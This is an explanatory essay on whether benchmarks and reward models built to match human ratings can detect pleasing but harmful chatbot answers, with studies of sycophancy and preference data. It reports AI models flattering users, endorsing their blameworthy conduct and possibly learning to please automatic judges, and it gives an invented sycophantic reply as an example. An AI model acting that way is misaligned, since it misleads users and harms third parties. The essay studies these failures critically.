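# Whether AI benchmarks built to match accepted ratings can detect pleasing but harmful behaviour

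## Ratings, benchmarks and answers that please but do harm

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue or answer whatever a person types. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models. People ask them many kinds of questions, so no single answer shows how good a model is, and developers compare models using benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers and a way of combining the scores into a total. Some designers build benchmarks to reproduce the verdicts that human raters have already given, or call their benchmarks valid because they match those verdicts. It is unclear whether such benchmarks can reveal answers that people like but that are wrong or harmful.

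### What a benchmark consists of

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) divides benchmarking into selecting the prompts, scoring the model's answer to each one, and aggregating the scores. In the simplest case, every question has a known answer, the model earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the average score is called accuracy.

Hofmann and colleagues observe that many attempts to improve benchmarks focus on how to combine the scores of individual answers and take the scores themselves as given. Statistical methods can then find some of the wrong scores. For example, Hofmann and colleagues noticed that questions that poorly separate strong models from weak ones often have a mistake in the answer key. Such a mistake is detectable because results on that question don't fit the results on the rest of the test. But if a scoring rule favours pleasing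 answers throughout the test, no question stands out, and this kind of check would find little.

Most requests people make to a chatbot, such as for advice about a quarrel or a clear explanation of a tax rule, have no single correct reply. The score must then come from the judgement of people or of an automatic judge, which is a second language model that scores or compares the first model's answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces the instructions for the judge in MT-Bench, an early benchmark for chatbots. The judge receives the user's question and two answers. It must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, disregard the order and length of the answers, and then choose one answer or declare a tie. Accuracy is one of six considerations, and the judge has to assess it without an answer key.

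### How people rate answers

The quickest way to rate a single answer is with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Raters can give more detail by scoring it on a scale. In Lambert's example, 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful, and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. The most common method in training is comparison, in which the rater sees two or more answers to the same prompt and says which is better, and sometimes by how much. Some interfaces allow a tie. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used an eight-point scale in its early work, which has no midpoint, so the rater had to favour one answer. Even when raters record how strongly they prefer an answer, training usually keeps only which one they preferred. Researchers call a collection of these choices preference data.

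The description of a top mark includes the word "correct", but raters can't guarantee this, because a rater who believes a false statement will mark it correct in good faith. Choosing the better of two answers is even weaker evidence of correctness. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often incorrect. It was only better than the alternative, perhaps because it was clearer or less wrong, and both answers may have been mistaken.

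Developers also use these ratings to train the models, through a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect preference data and use it to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how good people would find the answer. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

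The usual reward model rests on a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 50 per cent. If A scores one point higher, it is about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. It has no term for whether an answer is true, so a reward model trained on comparisons between two wrong answers learns which one people like better.

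Developers rarely rely on user ratings alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an over-flattering update to its GPT-4o model, lists several things its training rewards: correctness, safety, conformity with the company's written principles, and whether users like the answer. It also describes the tests OpenAI runs before releasing a model, including one that gives the model to a small number of users and looks at thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage. The same kind of ratings can thus shape a model and later help decide whether it is good enough, so a fault that raters reward in training has a fair chance of passing the test as well.

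### Approved but harmful answers

Approval and quality are separate properties of an answer, and they combine in four ways.

| | Good by an independent standard | Bad by an independent standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters approve** | Sound and welcome | Approved but harmful |
| **Raters disapprove** | Sound but unwelcome | Bad, and marked down |

An answer's rating determines its row in the table, but placing it in a column requires other evidence, such as a checked fact, a specialist's assessment or a record of what happened to the person who followed the advice. Such evidence is an independent criterion if it was not derived from the ratings. The top right cell matters most here. It contains approved but harmful answers, which raters favour although they are wrong or leave the user or somebody else worse off. These are often paired with sound but unwelcome answers, because a rater who chooses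 a pleasing error over an irritating correction puts one answer in each cell.

Suppose a woman tests positive for a rare disease and asks a chatbot what the result means. The chatbot replies, "The test is 99 per cent accurate, so there is a 99 per cent chance that you have the disease." The reply is clear and confident, but wrong. If one person in a thousand has the disease, and the test is wrong for 1 per cent of people with it and 1 per cent of people without it, then a thousand tests will produce about one true positive and ten false ones. Her chance of having the disease is therefore roughly one in eleven. Most raters would approve of the reply because they would miss the error.

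Suppose a man tells a chatbot that a friend cancelled dinner because her son had a fever. He has taken her off the guest list for his birthday and told their mutual friends that she is unreliable, and he asks whether he was right. The chatbot replies, "You did the right thing. People who care about you make an effort, and you do not owe her an explanation." No facts are hidden from him here, since he supplied them himself. He approves of the reply because it endorses what he did, which is also what is wrong with it. Much of the harm falls on his friend, who does not get to rate the reply.

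The two cases call for different remedies. A rater who learns the arithmetic of rare diseases would presumably change her mind about the test result. It is less clear what would change the mind of the man with the guest list. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, one with hypothetical chats and one with live ones. Participants rated the quality of flattering, validating answers about 9 per cent higher on average than that of answers without that slant. They also rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to use the model again for similar questions. Both differences favour the wrong answer, though they are moderate and are averages of stated opinion.

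### Sycophancy, warranted agreement and politeness

The reply about the guest list is an example of sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user when the situation calls for correction or qualification. Although researchers have studied sycophancy closely, it is only one source of approved but harmful answers. The reply about the medical test was not sycophantic, because the woman had expressed no view for the chatbot to echo.

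The term "sycophancy" once had a broader meaning. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces it to a 2021 discussion by Cotra of systems that resemble people who do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy", regardless of later consequences. The definition that became popular, from Sharma and colleagues, is narrower and covers only a tendency to give answers that fit the user's beliefs rather than truthful ones.

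Sycophancy can be defined exactly when a question has a known answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement as repeating a user's false claim, and genuine agreement as agreeing with a true one. A test that counts every "yes" as sycophancy cannot distinguish the two. The paper analyses only questions that the model answers correctly when the prompt is neutral, which avoids counting ignorance as deference.

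No answer key covers the man and his guest list. For such cases, *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule with three conditions, all of which must hold. The user must have given a cue, such as a belief or a hope for approval, and the answer must shift towards it. The shift must also damage what the paper calls epistemic integrity, for instance by leaving a doubtful premise unexamined or omitting a relevant alternative. The invented reply meets all three conditions, because the man plainly hopes for approval, the chatbot grants it, and the reply leaves out the sick child.

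Politeness does not meet these conditions. A chatbot could be kind to the man and still correct him by saying that a cancelled evening is disappointing, but that a child's fever is a good reason to cancel and his friend may be hurt by what he told the others. Agreement would not be sycophantic either if the friend had broken five engagements without any excuse, because the man's complaint would then have some foundation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, and concludes that nobody can measure it without first establishing whether the user's claim deserves support.

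According to *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers broadly agree that a model should not give way on matters of substance. Praise, validation and indirectness are faults only in some contexts, so anyone who tests for them has to decide when they are warranted. Li and colleagues have tested their own rule for this on only 48 items, and they call the result preliminary. A single sycophancy score can also hide different kinds of sycophancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) notes that two models with the same score may need different corrections, because one may be seeking approval and the other avoiding conflict.

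### Who does the rating

"Human ratings" may come from quite different people. The user asked the question, knows the circumstances and has a stake in the answer. A third party, such as a paid crowdworker, reads the exchange with less at stake and less knowledge of the circumstances. An expert has relevant training. In the medical test example, the user and the third party are both likely to miss the error, but a statistician would see it. Seeing the problem with the guest list takes no special knowledge, and a disinterested reader may well notice what the man prefers to overlook.

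Existing collections of preference data differ in the position of their raters. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues explain, Chatbot Arena gathers votes from real users of a public website, while Anthropic's HH-RLHF asked crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the requests themselves. A third collection, Community Alignment, recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. For conversations in which the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer of a pair than the less agreeable one. The margin was 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. These figures show that measured preferences vary between collections even for one kind of fault, but they do not isolate the effect of the rater's position, because the collections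 also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions to raters.

Lambert lists among the field's open questions whether keeping the person who wrote the prompt from rating the answers might guard against sycophancy. This is hard to do in a long conversation, because somebody else would have to choose, in real time, which answer the conversation continues from after each round.

Asking third parties instead of users to rate answers may also be insufficient to detect harmful behaviour. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) took about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, and had a GPT-5.6 model answer each post three times: without special instructions, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Both roles made the answers more soothing. The friend, however, more often endorsed the writer's own interpretation of events and moral verdict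 on others, and less often offered a different way of seeing them. The therapist did the opposite. Lay raters nevertheless found the versions similarly helpful and desirable. When lay raters were asked specifically about endorsement, their majority vote caught only 60 per cent of the instances that both of two clinically trained raters had identified, even though the lay raters had no stake in the disputes. It correctly passed 86 per cent of the answers without endorsement. The study does not establish that the endorsements hurt anyone. Chi and colleagues regard escalation as a plausible risk, but their standard is clinical judgement of the text, and they have no record of what happened to the writers.

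### The question in exact terms

A rating-matched benchmark is a test suite that its designers built to reproduce existing human ratings, or that they declare valid because its scores do so. The evidence for it is agreement, meaning how often or how closely its scores match the raters' judgements. For harmful answers that raters approve, the relevant measure is sensitivity, the share of truly harmful answers that the test flags. The question is whether a score designed to reproduce ratings can flag harmful answers that those ratings approve.

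An automatic judge can detect things that lay raters miss. Chi and colleagues also gave their detailed scoring guide to two language models, and both agreed substantially with the clinically trained raters on the behaviour that lay raters often missed. That comparison used the clinicians' ratings as the standard. If it had used the lay majority's ratings instead, every endorsement that the models caught and the lay raters missed would have counted as a model error.

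## How a benchmark is built to match human ratings

Arena-Hard-Auto is a benchmark of 500 prompts designed to predict how models would rank on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Collecting these votes takes too much time and money for developers to do it after every change to a model. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, offered the benchmark as an automatic substitute that costs about 20 dollars per model. They presented it as the first product of BenchBuilder, a general method for turning a large collection of user prompts into a test.

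### Choosing the prompts

BenchBuilder started from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. It removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts. It then converted each remaining prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped prompts with similar numbers into 4,000 topics.

GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, next gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities:

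- a specific, well-defined request
- a need for knowledge of a particular domain
- complexity
- a need for problem-solving
- a need for creativity
- a need for technical accuracy
- relevance to real-world applications

The pipeline dropped every prompt with fewer than six points and every topic whose prompts averaged fewer than five. Li, Chiang and colleagues randomly picked 250 of the more than 500 remaining topics and took two prompts from each.

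Only 17.9 per cent of 75,000 Chatbot Arena prompts reached six points when GPT-3.5-Turbo scored them in the same way. To check GPT-4-Turbo's scoring, the team compared its labels for 200 prompts with the majority label from three other language models, and they matched 85.6 per cent of the time. This shows that language models broadly agree on what makes a good test prompt, but not whether people would choose the same prompts.

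### What the filter discards

A prompt needs at least six of the seven qualities to pass. The man who asked whether he was right to drop his friend from the guest list has a real-world problem, and perhaps a complex one. But his question needs neither specialised knowledge nor technical accuracy, so it could score five at most. A personal question that did score six would still be removed if the rest of its topic scored badly. The paper gives "Flirty Texting Strategies" as an example of a low-scoring topic, while game development and mathematical proofs score high.

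The woman's question about her medical test is more likely to pass the filter because it has a correct answer, and finding that answer takes some statistics and careful reasoning. The filter therefore keeps some questions where an answer can please because the reader misses an error, but it removes most of those where an answer can please by taking the user's side.

Removing longer conversations also means that a benchmark cannot test whether a model keeps to a correct answer when a user rejects it and insists on a wrong one, because that exchange takes at least two turns. Li, Chiang and colleagues list the lack of multi-turn and non-English prompts as a limitation, and they acknowledge that their seven qualities may favour technical subjects.

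Yet the filter succeeded by the team's own standard. On a measure of agreement with Arena voters, explained below, the filtered benchmark scored 84.2 per cent, while two random samples of 500 Chatbot Arena prompts scored 57.5 and 66.1 per cent. The gap was wider when the team applied BenchBuilder to WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. There, the filtered prompts scored 88.6 per cent and a random sample scored 36.4 per cent.

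A narrower set of prompts predicts the votes better than a sample of what voters actually typed, because the benchmark has to predict the order of the models. Hard technical prompts separate strong models from weak ones, whereas almost any model can answer a greeting. If the models that write good code also tend to win votes on other prompts, a test of code and mathematics will reproduce the ranking even if it includes no requests for personal advice.

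### From verdicts to scores

Each model under test answers all 500 prompts. An automatic judge, GPT-4-Turbo in the main experiment, compares every answer with one from a fixed baseline model, an early version of GPT-4. The judge first writes its own solution, then gives its verdict on a five-point scale from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Because judges can favour whichever answer comes first, the judge repeats each comparison with the order reversed, producing 1,000 verdicts per model.

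The benchmark applies the Bradley-Terry formula, which reward models use to score individual answers, to whole models. It gives each model a single strength β in place of an answer's score r, and fits these strengths to the recorded verdicts. Because β is harder to read, the published score is the model's win rate against the baseline, which scores 50 by definition.

On the paper's leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a win rate of 79.3 per cent and the much smaller Llama 3 8B has a win rate of 20.6 per cent. If the baseline's strength is zero, these rates correspond to strengths of about 1.34 and −1.35. From the difference of 2.69, the formula predicts that Claude would beat Llama about 94 per cent of the time, although the judge never compared the two directly. The prediction assumes that one number can describe a model's strength. If a model was excellent at code but flattered users about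 personal matters, its number on this set of prompts would mostly reflect the code.

### Measuring agreement with the voters

Li, Chiang and colleagues propose three measures of a benchmark's quality. All three use bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the verdicts, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the scores each time. The first two use the spread of these scores to give each model a confidence interval, a range that probably contains its true score.

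**Separability** is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. It measures how often the benchmark distinguishes two models, whether or not it ranks them correctly.

**Agreement with confidence** compares the benchmark with a reference, here the ranking from Chatbot Arena votes. A pair of models earns 1 if both sources separate the two models and put them in the same order, −1 if both separate them but in opposite orders, and 0 if either source cannot separate them. The final figure is the average over all pairs. With four invented models, the calculation might look like this:

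| Pair | Arena votes | Benchmark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A is better | A is better | 1 |
| A and C | A is better | Unclear | 0 |
| A and D | A is better | A is better | 1 |
| B and C | B is better | C is better | −1 |
| B and D | B is better | B is better | 1 |
| C and D | Unclear | C is better | 0 |

The points add up to 2, and 2 divided by 6 pairs gives an agreement of 0.33.

**The pair rank Brier score** also takes into account the confidence of each prediction. For each pair, the benchmark gives a probability p that the first model is worse than the second. The outcome o is 1 if the first model is worse in the reference ranking and 0 if it is not. The score is the average of (p − o)² over all pairs, so lower is better. A correct prediction scores 0.01 if its probability was 0.9 and 0.16 if it was 0.6. A wrong prediction scores 0.81 and 0.36 respectively, so the score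 penalises confident errors more heavily.

All three measures compare pairs of models, and the second and third use the voters' ranking as the reference. None requires anyone to determine whether a particular answer was right.

### The comparison with MT-Bench and AlpacaEval

MT-Bench and AlpacaEval are earlier benchmarks that also use an automatic judge to estimate what people would prefer. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with one follow-up, for a total of 160 prompts. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with those of a baseline on 805 instructions. According to *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), these instructions come from five older test sets, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Li, Chiang and colleagues tested all three benchmarks on the same 20 models, using the April 2024 Chatbot Arena ranking as the reference.

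| | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with confidence | 90.9% | 26.6% | 82.5% |
| Separability | 87.4% | 22.6% | 83.2% |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 93.2% | 89.9% | 91.9% |
| Pair rank Brier score | 0.069 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Cost per model | $20 | $10 | $10 |

These figures come from the paper's table. The paper's text gives slightly different agreement figures, 90.8 per cent for Arena-Hard-Auto and 22.6 per cent for MT-Bench. The 98.6 per cent in the abstract comes from a version of the comparison that corrects both the votes and the judge's verdicts for style.

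Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench have similar rank correlations, which compare the order of the models and ignore uncertainty, but they differ greatly in separability. Arena-Hard-Auto separates 166 of the 190 possible pairs of the twenty models, while MT-Bench separates only 43. MT-Bench puts the models in roughly the right order, but most of its distinctions between them could be due to chance.

For Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench, agreement is higher than separability. The definition should not allow this, because a pair that the benchmark cannot separate earns no points. The calculation most likely left out pairs that the Arena votes could not separate. In the invented example, leaving out C and D would raise agreement from 0.33 to 0.40. This does not change which benchmark comes first, but it makes the percentages higher.

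Agreement also depends heavily on the judge. With the same prompts and answers, it was 90.9 per cent for GPT-4-Turbo, 84.8 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 66.7 for Claude 3 Opus and 65.6 for Llama 3 70B. A combination of the first two reached 91.5 per cent. Choosing the judge with the highest agreement means choosing the one that best predicts the voters, including where they are wrong.

### The current version

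Version 2.0 of Arena-Hard-Auto has 500 new hard prompts, which are more technical than before, and a separate set of 250 creative-writing prompts. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) counts 253 coding prompts and 247 mathematics prompts in the hard set, so none of it covers personal advice. In the benchmark's scoring, a slight preference counts twice as much as a tie, and a strong preference counts three times as much as a slight one.

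The official judge is Gemini 2.5, with GPT-4.1 as an alternative. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on training with human feedback, recommends Gemini on the grounds that GPT-4.1 rates OpenAI's own models substantially higher than other strong models.

Yorke tested how reliable the judge's individual verdicts are. She kept the 500 hard prompts and two models' answers fixed, and had GPT-4.1 judge them three times with identical instructions. The total score stayed within about one point, but an average of 21.2 per cent of prompts switched between win, tie and loss from one run to another. These changes mostly cancelled out in the total.

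She then told the judge to put factual and technical accuracy ahead of helpfulness. This time, 26.9 per cent of outcomes differed from the default, 6.7 percentage points more than repetition alone would explain. The total moved by only half a point, well within the margin of error, so a developer who looked only at the total could not tell whether the judge had put accuracy first. A developer using single verdicts to find bad answers would have to run the judge several times, because many verdicts change when it is run again.

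### Correcting for length, style and tone

People and automatic judges both tend to favour long answers with plenty of formatting. The designers of AlpacaEval 2.0 responded with length control, a regression that estimates how much of a model's success is due to the length of its answers and removes that part from its score. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, extended the idea to formatting and called it style control. They add terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

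P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))).

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one surface feature (length, headings, bold text or lists), and each γ is the weight of that feature. The regression estimates these weights and the strengths together from all the votes. If long answers win more often whichever model wrote them, the weight for length accounts for that advantage, and β estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

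The differences are proportional. For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, then rescaled. Before rescaling, answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by 0.02, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases.

Style control works as intended. When Li, Chiang and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to answer in as much detail as possible, its Arena-Hard-Auto score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8, below the ordinary version's 41.7. On Chatbot Arena, style control moved GPT-4o-mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Length had a much larger effect on scores than formatting did.

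Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, later tried the same approach on tone. It counted emojis and had a Gemini model sort answers into five classes from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time, perhaps because some users ask the chatbot to insult them for fun. After Arena corrected the ranking for tone, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 dropped, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

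Arena announced that it would soon add sentiment control to every leaderboard category. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which covers July 2025 to October 2026, has no entry for this change, but it does list other corrections of the same type. In May 2026, for example, Arena added a term to correct for the advantage models had when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of a conversation.

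### What the corrections cannot remove

A regression can remove only the effect of features that somebody has measured. Suppose two models reply to the man with the guest list. One tells him he did the right thing, and the other tells him that a sick child is a good excuse. The replies are equally long and friendly, and neither has any formatting, so every z is zero. If he votes for the first reply, his whole preference counts toward that model's strength in the formula.

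Sentiment control addresses the problem more directly, but it can't detect whether the chatbot agreed with the user's claims, because Arena instructed the Gemini model to ignore the user's messages and classify only the chatbot's tone. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports experiments in which validation kept its effect when the tone was neutral, so a calmer tone would not solve the problem either.

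Correcting for length can also remove some of the credit for quality. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang point out that their data are observational, and that a longer answer may be better because it explains its reasoning. The effect of style may also vary with the task. In August 2025, Arena found that style had a different effect in web search than in ordinary chat, and returned its search leaderboard to the uncorrected formula while it studied the difference.

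Style-controlled scores can also be hard to reproduce. *RLBFF* reports that the model DeepSeek-R1 had an official style-controlled score of 58.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto 2.0, but that rerunning the recommended script on the same answers gave 50.1. The score without style control was 48.0 both times.

A model can also please a judge in ways that the four style features do not capture. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, with rewards from another automatic judge. The trained model scored 90.8 per cent on the creative-writing prompts of version 2.0 and took second place. Style control was on, so length and formatting are unlikely to explain the score. The score does not show whether the model had learned to write well or had learned what automatic judges like.

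### Benchmarks for reward models, and reward models as voters

Developers also need to test the reward models that guide training. RewardBench, from 2024, gives a reward model prompts with two answers each, one of which the designers have labelled as better. The model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores that answer higher. RewardBench 2, from 2025, is harder because most of its prompts have four answers, only one of which is good.

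The source of the labels determines what such a test can detect. If "better" means that a rater preferred the answer, a reward model that scores validation as highly as the rater does will pass. Other labels record whether the code runs or the sum is correct. These don't depend on what raters prefer, so a reward model that scores a pleasing error above the correct answer will fail. Both versions of RewardBench include questions of this second kind, such as mathematics problems, so they are only partly built to match ratings.

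Arena has since replaced the voters with a reward model. Its AutoEval system learns from millions of Arena votes to score answers. When a new model appears, it answers prompts from real conversations, and the reward model compares its answers with existing ones. Arena uses these comparisons as votes and calculates the ranking in its usual way. In Arena's own test on models released after April 2026, the ranks had a correlation above 0.98 with those from human votes.

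AutoEval avoids one weakness of Arena-Hard-Auto because it can draw on the full range of what users ask. But Arena trains it directly on users' votes and presents it as better than general-purpose judges at predicting what people prefer. If users reward a chatbot for taking their side, a judge that accurately predicts their preferences will reward it too. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) dates AutoEval's launch to 30 July 2026, two weeks after the company began to rank models by factual accuracy alongside human preference.

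## Why raters approve of bad answers

Raters may approve of a bad answer because they like what it says, as the man with the guest list did, or because they miss what is wrong with it, as with the reply about the medical test.

### How often models take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (final version in *Science*, March 2026), a study by Stanford University researchers, measured how often 11 models endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. The first of its three sets of prompts contained 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a reply from a Reddit user or a professional advice columnist. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. The researchers chose only posts whose authors the forum had blamed. The third contained 6,560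 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document.

When the forum blamed a poster, the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases, and on average they endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful acts. The forum's verdicts may reflect the norms of Reddit users, but the result held when the researchers used paid crowdworkers' judgements instead.

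The paper reports that, overall, models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* presented this as a relative difference, with chatbots 49 per cent more likely than people to affirm a user's view. The underlying figures are in percentage points. According to a table in the study's 2025 preprint, people endorsed the user in 39.1 per cent of their replies to the advice requests. The models' rates ranged from 77 to 94 per cent and averaged about 87, which is 48 percentage points above the human rate and more than twice as high. A relative increase of 49 per cent would have put the models at only 58 per cent. The published 49 appears to be the average of the results for the three sets of prompts, which were 48, 51 and 47.

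These percentages leave out most of the answers. GPT-4o, used as an automatic judge, sorted the replies to the advice requests and harmful statements into four classes: explicit endorsement, explicit refusal to endorse, implicit endorsement and neutral. The main results count only the two explicit classes. For the advice requests, this excluded between 57 and 86 per cent of each model's answers and about 68 per cent of the human ones. The restriction was reasonable, because two human annotators agreed on only 49 per cent of answers when they used all four classes, but on 84 per cent when they used the explicit ones. If the excluded answers are added back to the total, the models explicitly endorsed the user in about 25 per cent of their replies, about twice the human rate of 12 per cent. Two of the smaller models, from Qwen and Mistral, were roughly level with people.

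### What endorsement does to people

The Stanford researchers then ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, to test how endorsement affects the people who receive it. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four forum posts. In one post, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the poster's conduct or said the poster was in the wrong.

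In the remaining experiment, participants chatted live with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief of being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
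| Written dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The figures compare people who received endorsement with people who received disapproval, on a scale from 1 to 7. Willingness to repair combines three statements: that the participant should apologise, should do something to make things better, and should change something about themselves. It was lower among those who received endorsement, by 28 and 21 per cent in two of the comparisons and by 10 per cent in the live chat, the most realistic of the three. In messages to the other person in the dilemma, 75 per cent of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received endorsement.

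In all three experiments, participants who received endorsement rated the replies as better, by up to 15 per cent. In the first and third, they also reported 6 to 8 per cent more trust in the model's competence and 6 to 9 per cent more in its integrity. A benchmark that matched these ratings would give higher scores to the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

In the first experiment, half of the replies had a neutral, machine-like style, and the other half had the same content in the style of a close friend. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt they were or on their willingness to repair the relationship.

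In the second experiment, participants read identical replies but believed that either a person or an AI had written them. They rated the supposedly human replies as better and more trustworthy. But the label made no significant difference to how much endorsement swayed them, so people can rate a reply lower and still be influenced by it just as much.

Asking raters whether an answer is biased may not help much. In the live chat, 7 per cent of participants who received endorsement described the model as objective or unbiased in their written comments, compared with 8 per cent of those who received disapproval, a difference that was not significant. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes another set of experiments, in which participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. A rater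 who judged bias this way would penalise the model that disagreed with her.

The Stanford experiments have several limitations as evidence about ratings. They had no neutral condition, so part of the higher score for endorsement may reflect a dislike of being condemned. Participants might have rated a kind but honest reply just as highly. Each person also saw only one reply, whereas a voter on Chatbot Arena compares two. For the live chats, the researchers sought conflicts in which either side might have had a point, so endorsement was not always the wrong response. Finally, the researchers measured people's intentions but did not check whether they later apologised.

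### How far collected ratings favour agreement

The replies in those experiments were deliberately very different, but the two answers in ordinary preference data are often much closer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined people's existing choices in Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each collection and kept those in which the user had made at least one claim. This left 12,759 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and 18,060 from HH-RLHF. Raters in Community Alignment choose among four answers, and splitting their choices into pairs added another 32,891 pairs.

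An automatic grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored each answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The researchers then took the share of pairs in which the chosen answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. In Chatbot Arena, for example, the chosen answer was more agreeable in 28.4 per cent of pairs and less agreeable in 19.8 per cent, a margin of 8.6 percentage points. In the other 51.8 per cent, both answers had the same score.

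| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid claim about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the overall preference for agreement is harmless, because a good answer usually agrees when a user states a true fact. Invalid moral claims are the worrying case. Users who made them needed correction, but voters in Chatbot Arena tended to choose answers that agreed, and raters in Community Alignment penalised agreement only weakly. A benchmark built to match those raters would barely distinguish a model that corrects users from one that doesn't.

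The margins also varied with how much was at stake for the user. Between low-stakes and high-stakes subjects, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF. One possible reason is that only the Chatbot Arena voters were asking on their own behalf, but the study did not test this.

When pairs that scored equally for agreeableness are excluded, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59 per cent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 per cent of the time in Community Alignment. If agreeableness caused these choices, a model that always agreed more than an otherwise equal rival would win about 59 per cent of the votes. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a difference in strength of about 0.36. This modest advantage could change the leaderboard order of two models with similar scores.

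These results all depend on an automatic grader, which can make mistakes. Three of the researchers labelled 299 pairs of prompts and answers, and the grader matched the majority label on 92 per cent of them. It did about as well on 99 further items labelled by five experts. However, the second check tested a yes-or-no judgement of whether agreement was inappropriate, while the margins depend on the finer scale from 0 to 6.

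Random errors by the grader would mostly make the measured margin smaller than the true one. A systematic error would be more serious. If the grader misclassified warm or detailed answers as agreeable, for instance, a preference for warmth or detail would look like a preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other automatic graders and found margins in the same direction. The overall result therefore does not depend on the peculiarities of one model, although all three graders could share a fault.

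### Whether ratings make models sycophantic

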